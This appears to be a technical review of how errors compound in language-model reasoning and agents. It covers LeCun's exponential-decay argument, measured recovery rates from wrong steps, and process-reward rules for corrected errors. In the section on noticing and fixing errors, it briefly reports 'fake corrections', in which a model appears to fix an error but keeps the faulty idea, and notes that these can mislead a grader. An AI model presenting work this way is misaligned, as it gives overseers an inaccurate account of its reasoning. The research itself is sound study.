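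In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) distinguish systematic errors, which recur in every sample, from idiosyncratic ones, which differ between samples. If a model doesn't know a fact, all its solutions may go wrong in the same way, and majority voting then selects the wrong answer. Arithmetic slips vary more between solutions, so voting removes many of them. Arbuzov and colleagues admit they cannot tell the two kinds apart in advance.

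Data on AI agents suggest that failures often have shared causes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, discusses results from METR, which measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. When an agent attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. The shared cause isn't necessarily a misconception, since some tasks are too hard for a given agent.

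An average success rate doesn't show this dependence. When an agent's average success rate on tasks of a certain length is 50%, two attempts at the same task both succeed 25% of the time if every task is equally hard. They both succeed 50% of the time if the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others.

Within a single chain, by contrast, the product of the step scores is too low when several steps share a possible source of error, such as a doubtful formula.

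### Are long outputs doomed?

The best-known use of the series picture is an argument against language models themselves. These models are autoregressive, which means that they write one token at a time, each based on the text so far. In the slides for a 2024 lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, supposes that every token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

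P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token independently has a probability e = 0.01 of being wrong, the probability that the whole answer is correct is 37% for 100 tokens and 13% for 200. LeCun concluded that the problem can't be fixed "without a major redesign".

The formula is the product law for a series of identical, independent components. LeCun calls the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. By September 2025, his slide stated this assumption next to the formula, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

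Independence matters less than it seems to, because the chain rule also covers dependent errors:

P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ),

where eᵢ is the risk at token i if the text has stayed within the set of correct answers until then. The probability goes to zero if these risks stay above some fixed level, but it doesn't have to if they shrink. With a risk of 0.01/i² at token i, for instance, an answer of any length is correct with probability above 98%.

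The argument also depends on which texts count as correct answers. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) states it for a problem with one correct response, which the model has to reproduce token by token, so any wrong token makes the response wrong by definition. Most questions have many acceptable responses, and if only the final answer matters, these include texts that make a mistake and later fix it. A wrong token takes the text out of the set of correct answers only if no acceptable continuation remains, so e can be far below the rate of wrong tokens.

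### Is the error rate constant?

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that only a few key tokens carry much risk, such as factual claims and logical operators. They replace the formula with

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate and e_non is the much lower rate for the rest. They cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context. If a text has 1,000 tokens, 90 of them key, and only those carry a risk of 1%, it is correct with probability 0.40. With a risk of 1% at every token, the probability would be 0.00004.

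But if the share of key tokens stays at 9%, the probability still falls exponentially, to about 0.0001 at 10,000 tokens. In this argument, the decline is slower than exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues present that slower growth as a hypothesis, and they note that nobody has yet measured all three quantities on the same test.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiment shows how unequal the risk of error can be across steps. Their puzzle has several paths leading out from a centre, and the model has to write down the one that ends at the goal. Choosing the first step requires looking ahead, while every later step only requires following the chosen path. Standard training failed to teach models to make the first choice. If there are five paths and the model guesses, it succeeds one time in five, however long the path is.

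Errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. Each turn, the models looked up a word and added its number to a running total. Almost all of them got the first turn right, but accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy also fell with an error-free history, so length alone caused some of the decline.

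As in *The Deterministic Horizon*, this effect begins only after the first error, so it makes recovery harder but doesn't make a flawless run less likely. Larger models also showed the effect, but models trained to think before answering did not. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. If that is the length at which it succeeds half the time, it corresponds to a constant error rate of about 0.03% per step.

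A step also doesn't have a fixed reliability across tasks, since a model can be more likely to get the same step wrong in a longer task. Zhao ran four experiments with two open reasoning models and compared their accuracy on steps shared by a short and a long version of a task. In all four, accuracy on the shared steps was lower when the model had to do twice as many steps in total. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop.

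Agents show a similar pattern. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of different lengths. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks. If its risk of failure per unit of task length were constant, it should have solved about 33% of tasks four times as long, but it solved 22.2%.

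The paper concludes that reliability generally falls faster than a constant risk predicts, but its averages for the longer tasks don't support this. Across all ten models, success was 76.3% on short tasks, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. A constant risk would have reduced success to about 34% on the long tasks, so the observed decline was slower than predicted, though averaging models of unequal strength makes this comparison less precise.

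A constant risk can nevertheless fit the overall curve quite well. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that it roughly fits METR's results when task length is measured by the time a person needs. Under a constant risk, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and it should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. Later analyses found that success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant risk predicts, and some researchers concluded that the risk declines as an agent works through a task.

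Zhao proves that such a curve can't establish this. Suppose an agent has a constant risk of 1% per step on half of its tasks and 10% on the other half. Its overall success rate is 63% at 10 steps, 47% at 20 and 34% at 40. A single constant risk fitted to the 10-step figure would predict 39% at 20 steps and 15% at 40. The curve flattens even though the risk within each task stays the same, because the agent has already failed most of the harder tasks and success at longer lengths depends mainly on the easier ones.

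### Can later text undo an error?

The formula assumes that nothing written later can repair a mistake. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes this an explicit condition in its own version of the argument, requiring that extending two texts never brings them closer together.

The forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* led to an early debate about this premise. One commenter pointed out that a model writing out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so the risk of a wrong answer can fall as the text grows. A defender of the argument replied that generated text drifts further and further from the human text the model learned from, so the model has to rely more and more on generalisation. The post's author answered that a text has to make sense but doesn't have to match what a person would have written. The first commenter's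 point is enough to refute the formula as a general claim about final answers. How well models cope with their own unusual text is an empirical question, and the results on past errors suggest that the concern about drift was justified for models that don't think first.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests comparing the formula with a model that allows recovery. The text is either on track or off track. At each step it goes off track with probability e if it was on track, and returns with probability r if it was off. After n steps, it is on track with probability

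r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) · (1 − e − r)ⁿ.

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.05, the probability of being on track is 0.83 after 100 steps and stays there. Without recovery, it would be 0.37 after 100 steps and keep falling towards zero. Even a low rate of recovery therefore greatly changes the long-run result if success means ending on track, but it has no effect if success means never making an error.

An external checker can provide the recovery. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that a program wrapped around the model could detect an error, go back and try another step. The chain would still be a series system, but each component would have backups. Suppose each step is right with probability 0.9, a perfect checker rejects every wrong step, and the model gets three attempts at each. A step then succeeds with probability 0.999, and a chain of a hundred steps succeeds with probability 0.905, compared with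 about 0.00003 without the checker.

Checking only the newest step may not be enough. Chen and Li (2024), in *Toward Adaptive Reasoning in Large Language Models with Thought Rollback*, describe three ways in which reasoning that only moves forward can fail:

- A bad step makes all the following ones wrong.
- A bad step does no immediate damage but causes a failure many steps later.
- A correct step leads in an unhelpful direction.

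Their method has the model examine the whole chain and restart just before the first bad step. A rule that multiplies every score in the text, including those of the abandoned steps, would still penalise the solution for an error that no longer affects its answer. Jia and colleagues avoid this problem in their main analysis by considering only reasoning without self-correction.

### Cutting the same text into more steps

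In LeCun's formula, n depends on how the text is divided into tokens. If one tokeniser splits an answer into 100 tokens and another splits the same answer into 200, a constant e of 0.01 gives probabilities of 37% and 13% that the answer is correct. For the second tokeniser to give the same probability as the first, its e would have to be about 0.005. An error rate per token is therefore meaningful only if the tokeniser is specified.

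Dividing reasoning into steps raises the same problem. *DAG-Math* notes that there is more than one way to do it, and limits each step to a single conclusion to make the graph unique. But the choice of division shouldn't change the reliability of the text. Splitting a line between two inferences turns one component into two in series, with the same combined reliability. Splitting a line in an abandoned attempt adds a score to the list without adding a component to the system.

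Writing out more of the work is different, because it changes the text. A model that calculates 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 = 408 may be right more often than one that writes the result immediately, even though its solution has more steps that could go wrong.

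## How often do reasoning models recover from a wrong step?

LeCun's formula leaves no room for repair. The simplest way to add it is to suppose that each step is right with probability p, and that the model catches and repairs a wrong step on the spot with probability c. Each step then ends up right with probability p + (1 − p)c. If the steps are independent, all n of them end up right with probability

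P = [p + (1 − p)c]ⁿ.

For 50 steps at p = 0.98, this gives:

| Chance of repair, c | Each step ends up right | All 50 steps end up right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.364 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.605 |
| 0.9 | 0.998 | 0.905 |

Raising c from 0 to 0.9 does as much good as cutting the error rate per step from 2% to 0.2%.

The formula leaves out false alarms, in which the model replaces a right step with a wrong one. If this happens to a right step with probability f, each step ends up right with probability p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c. With c = 0.9 and f = 0.01, success over 50 steps drops from 0.905 to 0.552. If f is above 0.018, checking makes the model less accurate than not checking at all, because right steps are 49 times as common as wrong ones.

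The formula also assumes that the model corrects a wrong step immediately and makes no new errors in doing so. If it corrects the step only after generating ten more that depend on it, it has to redo those ten as well, and at p = 0.98 it gets all ten right only 82% of the time.

### After a wrong start

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much a bad first step lowers accuracy. They sampled 64 solutions to each of 60 AIME problems from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They defined the first step as everything before the model wrote "Alternatively", which usually marks a change of approach. To grade that step, they stopped the model there and made it answer immediately.

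When that early answer was wrong, the final answer was right about 40% less often. The drop was 43% on the hardest problems and 33% on the easiest. But an early answer can be wrong only because the first step didn't get far enough, so some of these "wrong" steps may contain no mistake.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Liao and colleagues took a correct write-up by the model, removed the sentences that revealed the answer, and gave it back as the first step of a new attempt. The model then answered 94.8% of the problems correctly. When they changed the result in the text by 1 or 10, accuracy fell to 28.5%. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. A nearly complete solution with one wrong number is probably a persuasive error, but both models had everything they needed to catch it.

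Larger models seem to recover better. The same paper includes a benchmark of 53 competition problems, each with a faulty first step. Most of the models tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower than when they started from scratch, a difference of about two to six problems. The largest, Qwen3-235B, did no worse. The test is severe because Liao and colleagues kept only faulty steps from which two smaller models had failed to recover.

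### After the first answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep thinking. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined this later text in 3,427 solutions from each of eight models, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. They used a language model to find every candidate answer in each solution, and compared each candidate with the next.

Over 90% of the models' reflections after a first answer confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. Usually, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

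The 2% is a share of all reflections, most of which follow an answer that is already right, so it isn't an estimate of c. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time and reflection raises that to 82%, reflection has fixed a tenth of the wrong answers, on net. The study also can't detect repairs the model makes before it reaches any answer.

Those earlier repairs may matter more. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on solutions cut off at different points, from just after the first candidate answer to just after the sixth. Training on the longest versions raised accuracy by 4.05 points more than training on the shortest, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. They suspect that the longer solutions show several routes to the same answer. The models could also have learned to check themselves earlier, which would count as a better first answer.

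Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *FoE*, short for "forest of errors". They arrange the errors in a solution into trees, where each error grows out of an earlier one. They compared the first complete solution in a chain with the later ones, using five models on competition problems and graduate-level science questions. Their figures imply that the later solutions corrected between 1% and 8% of the wrong first ones. More often, a right first solution was followed by wrong ones.

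This seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that reflection raised accuracy in all eight models. The results may differ because a model can write a wrong second solution without adopting it as its answer. In both studies, however, the chance of repair at this late stage was far below the 0.5 in the table above.

Errors that survive until the model answers are probably the ones that are hard to correct. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) asked two models for their current answer at intervals while they were thinking. When the current answer was wrong and all the recent answers (up to four) matched it, a Qwen3 model corrected it within another 256 tokens 10% of the time, and a DeepSeek model 5% of the time. When fewer than half matched, the rates were 31% and 28%. The chance of repair therefore depends on how settled the error is, which a single value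 of c doesn't capture.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models seldom changed their approach midway without prompting, and that their solutions were generally less accurate when they did. This may be because models change course more often when they are struggling. When the researchers prompted the change, accuracy improved, especially where the model was uncertain.

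### Noticing an error and fixing it

To recover, a model has to detect an error and then fix it, so c is the chance of detecting the error multiplied by the chance that the fix works.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *QFFT, Question-Free Fine-Tuning for Adaptive Reasoning*, ran an experiment that bears on whether models notice errors. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the opening steps of other models' solutions, some with errors and some without, and let it continue. The model showed reflective behaviour, such as rechecking a calculation, after 71.2% of the openings with errors and 42.6% of the correct ones.

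The model clearly responds to errors, but if one opening in ten contains an error, 84% of its reflections follow correct reasoning. Reflecting on correct reasoning wastes tokens but does little harm if the model then confirms the step, as it usually does. The experiment counted reflections, not successful repairs, so the 71.2% is closer to an upper limit on c than to an estimate of it.

Jiang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, through an inserted prompt, that there was an error, and sorted its responses into three kinds. In a true correction, the model finds the error and fixes it. In a refusal, it denies the error or leaves it in place. In a fake correction, it edits the text but keeps reasoning from the same faulty idea.

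| Where the prompt came | True | Fake | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the first solution | 67.1% | 32.4% | 0.5% |
| During later solutions | 4.7% | 64.2% | 31.1% |

All the errors came from the first fifth of the reasoning, so the second row shows how a small model handles an error it has relied on for a long time. It almost never refuses at first, but by the later solutions it hardly ever makes a real correction, even when told that something is wrong. A fake correction can also mislead a grader, since a step that announces a fix looks like progress.

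Multiplying the 71.2% by the 67.1% gives a c of about 0.48, but this is only a rough estimate because the two figures come from different models and tasks.

Stronger models also notice mistakes without fixing them. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, gave eleven models 400 rebus puzzles, which hide a word or phrase in pictures and the arrangement of letters. In 33% to 67% of the solutions where a model explicitly noticed a conflict, depending on the model, it made no effective revision afterwards. Models also found better ideas and then dropped them. Doubao 2.1 Pro, the worst in this respect, failed to keep 653 of the 1,084 improvements it found.

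### Injected errors and natural errors

The highest recovery rates come from experiments in which researchers insert the error themselves. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open models at five points in the models' own correct solutions. They inserted disruptions such as a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact or unrelated text, and let each model continue eight times. In most cases, the models still solved nearly every problem in at least five of the eight continuations. Even after five successive wrong steps, with some reasoning between them, the two strongest models stayed above 99%.

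Early interruptions did more damage, and larger models recovered better. Recovery depended much more on the model that continued the reasoning than on the one that started it. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when it took over from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. That small model recovered on 67.1% when it took over from QwQ-32B, only slightly more than the 65.3% it managed with its own openings.

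Recovering from a wrong step typically made a solution 9% to 32% longer, although one model, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote nearly five times as much. Expressing doubt seems to be part of how the models recover, since phrases such as "wait" became more common right after an interruption. When the researchers paraphrased the earlier reasoning in a more confident style, the models expressed less doubt and got more answers wrong.

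These rates are probably too high to use as c. The researchers chose problems that every model had already solved, so the models could do all the steps. Some of the inserted steps also may not have been wrong. In the paper's example, a two-digit number with a 5 placed in front of it is 12 less than nine times the number, and the supposedly wrong step restates this condition correctly.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 near the start of the models' thinking. Qwen3-4B openly corrected its reasoning in 42.7% of grade-school problems and 81.9% of the harder MATH-500 problems. Three R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters did so in under 6% of the grade-school problems. In 55% to 78% of the grade-school problems, these R1 models finished thinking with the wrong result but still wrote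 the right answer.

Without an inserted error, this late rescue occurred in at most 1.9% of all questions, but in most questions the thinking had not ended with a wrong result. Among the grade-school problems where it had, the R1 models wrote the right answer in 7% to 11% of cases, which is still far below the rate with inserted errors.

The main reason is probably that whatever caused a natural error is still there when the model checks its work. If the model misread the question or doesn't know a theorem, it will probably approve the same mistake when it rereads it, which is another common-cause failure. An injected slip has no such cause, and the model can easily see what is wrong because it would rarely have written something like 3 + 4 = 6 itself.

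Natural errors may also be less visible. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) separates corrections that respond to an explicit error, such as a contradiction or a failed check, from those that begin with doubt alone. Reasoning models consistently made corrections that began with doubt alone, while ordinary language models almost never did. But most corrections in reasoning models still responded to explicit errors, and these can't help when the reasoning gradually goes wrong without any obvious mistake.

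*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models fail to fix errors because they can't or because they don't try. It placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Fourteen open models without reasoning training were on average 64.5% less successful when the error appeared to be their own. At that rate, a model that got the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error would get it about 28% of the time after its own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, so these models could fix the errors but usually didn't try.

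Tsui then took errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as someone else's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, so prompting a model to look again may not help with most of them. The sample leaves out errors the models had already fixed, so it too probably makes recovery look rarer than it is.

The simple formula's prediction depends heavily on which errors are used to estimate the recovery rate c. At p = 0.98, it predicts that 95% of 50-step chains succeed if c is 0.95, the estimate from injected errors, but only 38% if c is 0.05, the estimate from stubborn natural errors. The true recovery rate for natural errors is probably between 0.05 and 0.95, because injected errors are easier to recover from and most studies of natural errors begin after the model has made the easy repairs.

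One way to avoid both problems is to count all the solutions in which something went wrong. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) did this for models with and without reasoning training. Solutions with no detected failure had the right answer 96% to 99% of the time. When a solution had at least one failure, reasoning models were still right 23.0% of the time on a set of visual puzzles. On tasks like this one, where step-by-step work helps, they recovered two to three times as often as ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a logic test, ordinary models recovered more often, at 24.5%. Among solutions with a failure, those in which the model corrected itself were right 39 percentage points more often than the rest.

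### Recent frontier models and agents

Most of the figures so far come from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, many of them from 2025. Guo and colleagues provide some of the few measurements on large models from 2026. They compared the first answer in each visible chain of thought with the final one:

| Model | Wrong first answers corrected, % | Right first answers lost, % |
|---|---|---|
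| Qwen 3.8 Max | 22.8 | 5.9 |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.8 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.0 | 4.1 |

For some models, false alarms cancel much of the benefit of changing answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained only 0.6 points overall, while Qwen 3.8 Max gained 8.4.

The comparison is unfair to models that hide most of their reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol showed an average of 105 characters per puzzle, about one sentence, while Kimi K3 showed over 19,000. If a model corrects a mistake in its hidden reasoning, the correction is either counted as a right first answer or missed entirely. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect record on right answers is also weak evidence, since only 4.5% of its visible first answers were right. Rebus puzzles depend on seeing a picture in a new way, so the rates may not apply to mathematics.

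Agents have an advantage over models that only write, because they can see the results of their actions. An agent that types into the wrong field can see this in the next screenshot, whereas a wrong line of algebra produces no such signal. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors that agents made while using computers and websites. The agents recovered without help from 54.8% of the errors in desktop tasks (46% to 66% across three models) and 32.8% of those in web tasks. They ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, so newer agents may do better.

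But actions can be harder to undo than lines of reasoning. *SecondChance* (2026) let agents continue from a point where an error had already occurred, and measured separately how often they corrected the error and how often they recovered completely. Without help, no model recovered completely in more than 21% of runs in any of the three test environments. With a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol had the best result, 34%. In one environment, it corrected 43% of the errors but recovered completely in only 19% of runs. Some errors could not be fixed, which lowers all these rates.

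Agents can also succeed without fixing an earlier error. In AppWorld, one of the three environments, 40 of the 84 successful continuations left the original error in place. A rule that treats every error as fatal would wrongly count all 40 as failures.

### Is a wrong step permanent?

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) theoretically analyses a model that makes repeated attempts at a problem and keeps the failed ones in its context. After each failure, the model marks one step as wrong, which makes it less likely to take that step again. If it finds the *earliest* wrong step often enough, the number of attempts it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps times the number of options at each step. If the attempts are independent, it can need exponentially many.

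Late detection removes this advantage. If a solution has 20 steps and the model marks errors in the first half only after ruling out every wrong step in the second half, its chance of getting the first step right may not improve at all in the first 1,000 or so attempts. False alarms, where the model marks a right step as wrong, do less damage here than in the simple formula. The model can return to that step later, so the number of attempts grows only in proportion to the false-alarm rate.

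Wolf and colleagues also measured how the chance of success changes along real chains. They cut solutions to AIME 2025 problems about every 1,000 tokens and sampled continuations from each cut to get a value score for that point. Their main results are for an R1 model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

In solutions that ended with the right answer, the chance of success usually rose towards 1 in several stages, with occasional reversals. In the others, it fluctuated but stayed low. Most self-corrections in the successful solutions changed the chance of success only slightly, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot.

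The climb is partly a result of selection, since any solution chosen for its right answer must end with a value near 1. The reversals, where the value drops and then rises, are better evidence that the model can recover from an error, because a permanent error would make the chance of success drop to 0 and stay there. Some of the smaller movements are probably sampling noise.

With value scores, the product and the minimum would still penalise a solution for such a drop even if it later recovered. However, the failed chains in this experiment had a low chance of success almost throughout, so many of them probably failed because the problem was too hard for the model, and repairing a single step would not have been enough.

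## How should reward treat an error that is later corrected?

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) includes an eleven-step solution in which a model has to find which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. The first four steps set up the problem correctly. At step 5 the model divides Briana's distance of 4 by her time of 2.5 and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6. Steps 6 and 7 use this number to put Carla second. Step 8 rechecks the calculation but divides 2.5 by 4, so it confirms the mistake. At step 9 the model rejects 0.625 and gets 1.6, and the last two steps correctly name Briana.

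Suppose a PRM gives each of the seven sound steps a correctness score of 0.95 and each of the four faulty steps 0.05. Suppose also that the value score, which is the chance of reaching a right answer, is 0.9 for each of the first four steps, then 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 during the mistake, and 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 after the repair. The table compares this solution with a version that stops at step 8 and answers "Carla", which lowers that step's value score from 0.4 to 0.01.

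| Rule | Correctness, repaired | Correctness, unrepaired | Value, repaired | Value, unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.0000044 | 0.0000051 | 0.037 | 0.001 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A reward for right answers should at least rank the repaired solution above the unrepaired one. With correctness scores, the product ranks the repaired solution slightly lower because its three extra steps, each scored 0.95, shrink the product. The minimum is the same for both. With value scores, all four rules rank the repaired solution higher, but the minimum still scores it far below a solution whose value stayed at 0.9.

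The correctness scores in the table also depend on how the PRM defines a correct step. Steps 6 and 7 follow correctly from a wrong number, so a PRM that scores each step given the earlier ones might score them highly. A PRM that scores whether everything *so far* is correct would give low scores to every step from the fifth onwards, including the right answer, so even using only the last score would fail to reward the correction. Conditional Reward Modeling, the product method of Zhang, Shan and colleagues, has a similar limitation. Its running score can never rise, so if the PRM wrongly scores a slip as a fatal error, later steps cannot make up for it.

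### Labels that allow for recovery

Yang and colleagues label a step after an error as wrong if it builds on the error without correcting it or trying something new (error propagation), and as right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach (error cessation). They label the final step as right if its answer matches the known one. The runners solution gets the labels 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1.

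They tested three PRMs on solutions with right answers to see whether existing PRMs needed such labels. The figures are the percentage of these solutions that each PRM accepted.

| PRM | Every step correct | Errors made and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98 | 88 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93 | 59 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79 | 27 |

The last row is surprising, because *Math-Shepherd*'s sampled labels should not penalize an error that the model can still correct. But that PRM was trained on short solutions, and solutions with corrections are probably longer, so unfamiliar text may account for part of the drop.

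To create their training data, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write long solutions divided into steps by meaning instead of by line breaks. They ran it on problems from the MATH training set and from AIME competitions between 1983 and 2023. OpenAI's o1, given the known answers, then labelled every step, producing about 1.7 million labels. People who checked a sample accepted 96.3% of o1's judgements, counting a judgement as correct only if both the label and the stated reason were right. GPT-4o scored 66.8% on the same check, so this kind of labelling depends on a strong judge.

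Sampling can label a wrong step as correct when later steps fix the error. If a model completes the runners solution eight times from step 5, at least one completion may well catch the slip, which gives step 5 a hard label of 1. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses this by having a language model search the later reasoning for corrections. A step's label changes to incorrect if the later text had to fix a flaw in it.

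The resulting PRM ranked solutions by their last score. Choosing among 64 solutions, it was right on 81.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 77.8% for the best of five other PRMs. It tied for first place on AIME 2024, with eight of the 30 problems right. It also led at judging single steps, with an F1 of 82.8 against 76.8, though o1 had helped to label both the test steps and the training data.

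Its lead was larger where solutions contained more words that signal rethinking, such as "reconsider". It beat the average of the other PRMs by 0.4 points on grade-school problems, where solutions averaged 2.5 such words, and by 8 points on AIME, where they averaged 12. Harder problems differ in other ways too, so this only suggests that the new labels are responsible.

### Better labels or just more of them?

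A more direct test keeps the same judge and varies how much of each solution the PRM learns from. One PRM learned from all the steps. A second learned from the same solutions, but only up to the first error. A third also learned only up to the first error, but from more solutions, to match the first PRM's number of labelled steps. The figures are best-of-N accuracies, in per cent.

| Problems and N | Up to first error | Up to first error, extra solutions | All steps |
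|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 78.6 |
| MATH-500, 16 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 77.6 |
| MATH-500, 32 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| MATH-500, 64 | 78.0 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2024, 8 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| AIME 2024, 64 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 23.3 |

With the same solutions, using all the steps always helped, but by as little as one problem in 500. With the same number of labels, the advantage mostly disappeared on MATH-500 and was only one or two problems on AIME. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from getting more labels from each solution.

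However, best-of-N selection by the last score is a weak test of these labels. It uses only the PRM's score for the final step, while the labels mainly affect how the PRM scores the middle steps. Those middle scores would matter much more in reinforcement learning, which these experiments didn't include.

### A score that can break and be repaired

Recovery can also be part of the aggregation rule. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, train a PRM to estimate two probabilities at each step: bₜ, that the step breaks reasoning that was sound, and cₜ, that it repairs reasoning that was broken. The probability that the reasoning is sound after step t is then

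gₜ = gₜ₋₁ · (1 − bₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁) · cₜ, starting from g₀ = 1.

The final gₜ is the solution's score. In the runners example, let b be 0.95 at step 5, c be 0.9 at step 9, and both be 0 everywhere else. The score drops to 0.05 at step 5, stays there through step 8, and rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.905 at step 9. If every c is 0, meaning no error can be repaired, the formula reduces to the product of the correctness scores (1 − bₜ), and the score stays at 0.05.

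To test that special case, the researchers trained a version with c fixed at 0. Accuracy fell from 74.4% to 73.6% in best-of-N, from 72.2% to 68.9% in a search that keeps the best partial solutions, and from 65.4% to 63.2% in reinforcement learning. Repair seems to matter more when a PRM scores unfinished reasoning than when it selects among finished answers.

The full method's lead in reinforcement learning depends entirely on one test set, AIME. GRPO with checked answers alone averaged 63.0% on the same six test sets, 2.4 points below the full method. The full method scored 38.9% on AIME against GRPO's 23.3%, but GRPO was slightly ahead on the other five sets together.

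The PRM also had few examples of repairs to learn from, because its human labels came from Lightman and colleagues' data, where labeling mostly stops at the first error. It had to learn c largely from whether final answers were right. When a language model judged about 10,000 pairs of steps, the predicted c was generally higher for real repairs than for steps that left an error in place.

### Scoring the argument as it stands

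Jia and colleagues restrict their weakest-link method to reasoning without self-correction, but an appendix sketches how to extend it. They represent the state of an argument as a dependency graph whose nodes are premises, intermediate conclusions and the final answer. The state contains an error if any node is false or doesn't follow from the nodes that point to it.

Ordinary steps only add nodes, so an error stays in the graph and the weakest-link principle holds. A correction, however, can delete nodes. In the runners example, step 9 removes the speed of 0.625 and the rankings that relied on it, then adds the corrected speed of 1.6 and a new ranking. The final graph has no faulty node, so its weakest link is sound, even though four of the eleven steps were wrong.

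To use an existing PRM, one would rewrite the graph after each step as an argument with no backtracking and have the PRM estimate the probability that the argument contains an error. If the estimate falls, the step has improved the argument, and if it rises, the step has added an error or made one worse.

This is the cleanest answer to corrected errors because it keeps the strict standard and changes only what the standard applies to. Jia and colleagues propose it without testing it in an experiment. Deciding what each correction deletes would be the difficult part. If a model changes 0.625 to 1.6 but leaves Carla in second place, the old ranking must stay in the graph as a fault. Small models often make fake corrections of this kind, and a converter that treated the word "wait" as proof of a correction would delete errors that still affect the answer.

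### Credit for the steps that the answer uses

In formal logic, a program can track which steps an answer depends on. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, make a model state, for every step, which earlier conclusions it uses and which rule of logic it applies. A solver then checks whether the step's conclusion follows. Their method traces these links back from the answer and marks every step the answer depends on. Only the marked steps get credit for a right answer or blame for a wrong one.

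An abandoned mistake gets neither, but every step also earns a separate reward for passing the logic checks. An invalid step therefore tends to lose some reward even if the answer never uses it. The method improved accuracy on three sets of logic problems with four models. It relies on premises already written in formal logic, which most mathematical chains of thought don't have.

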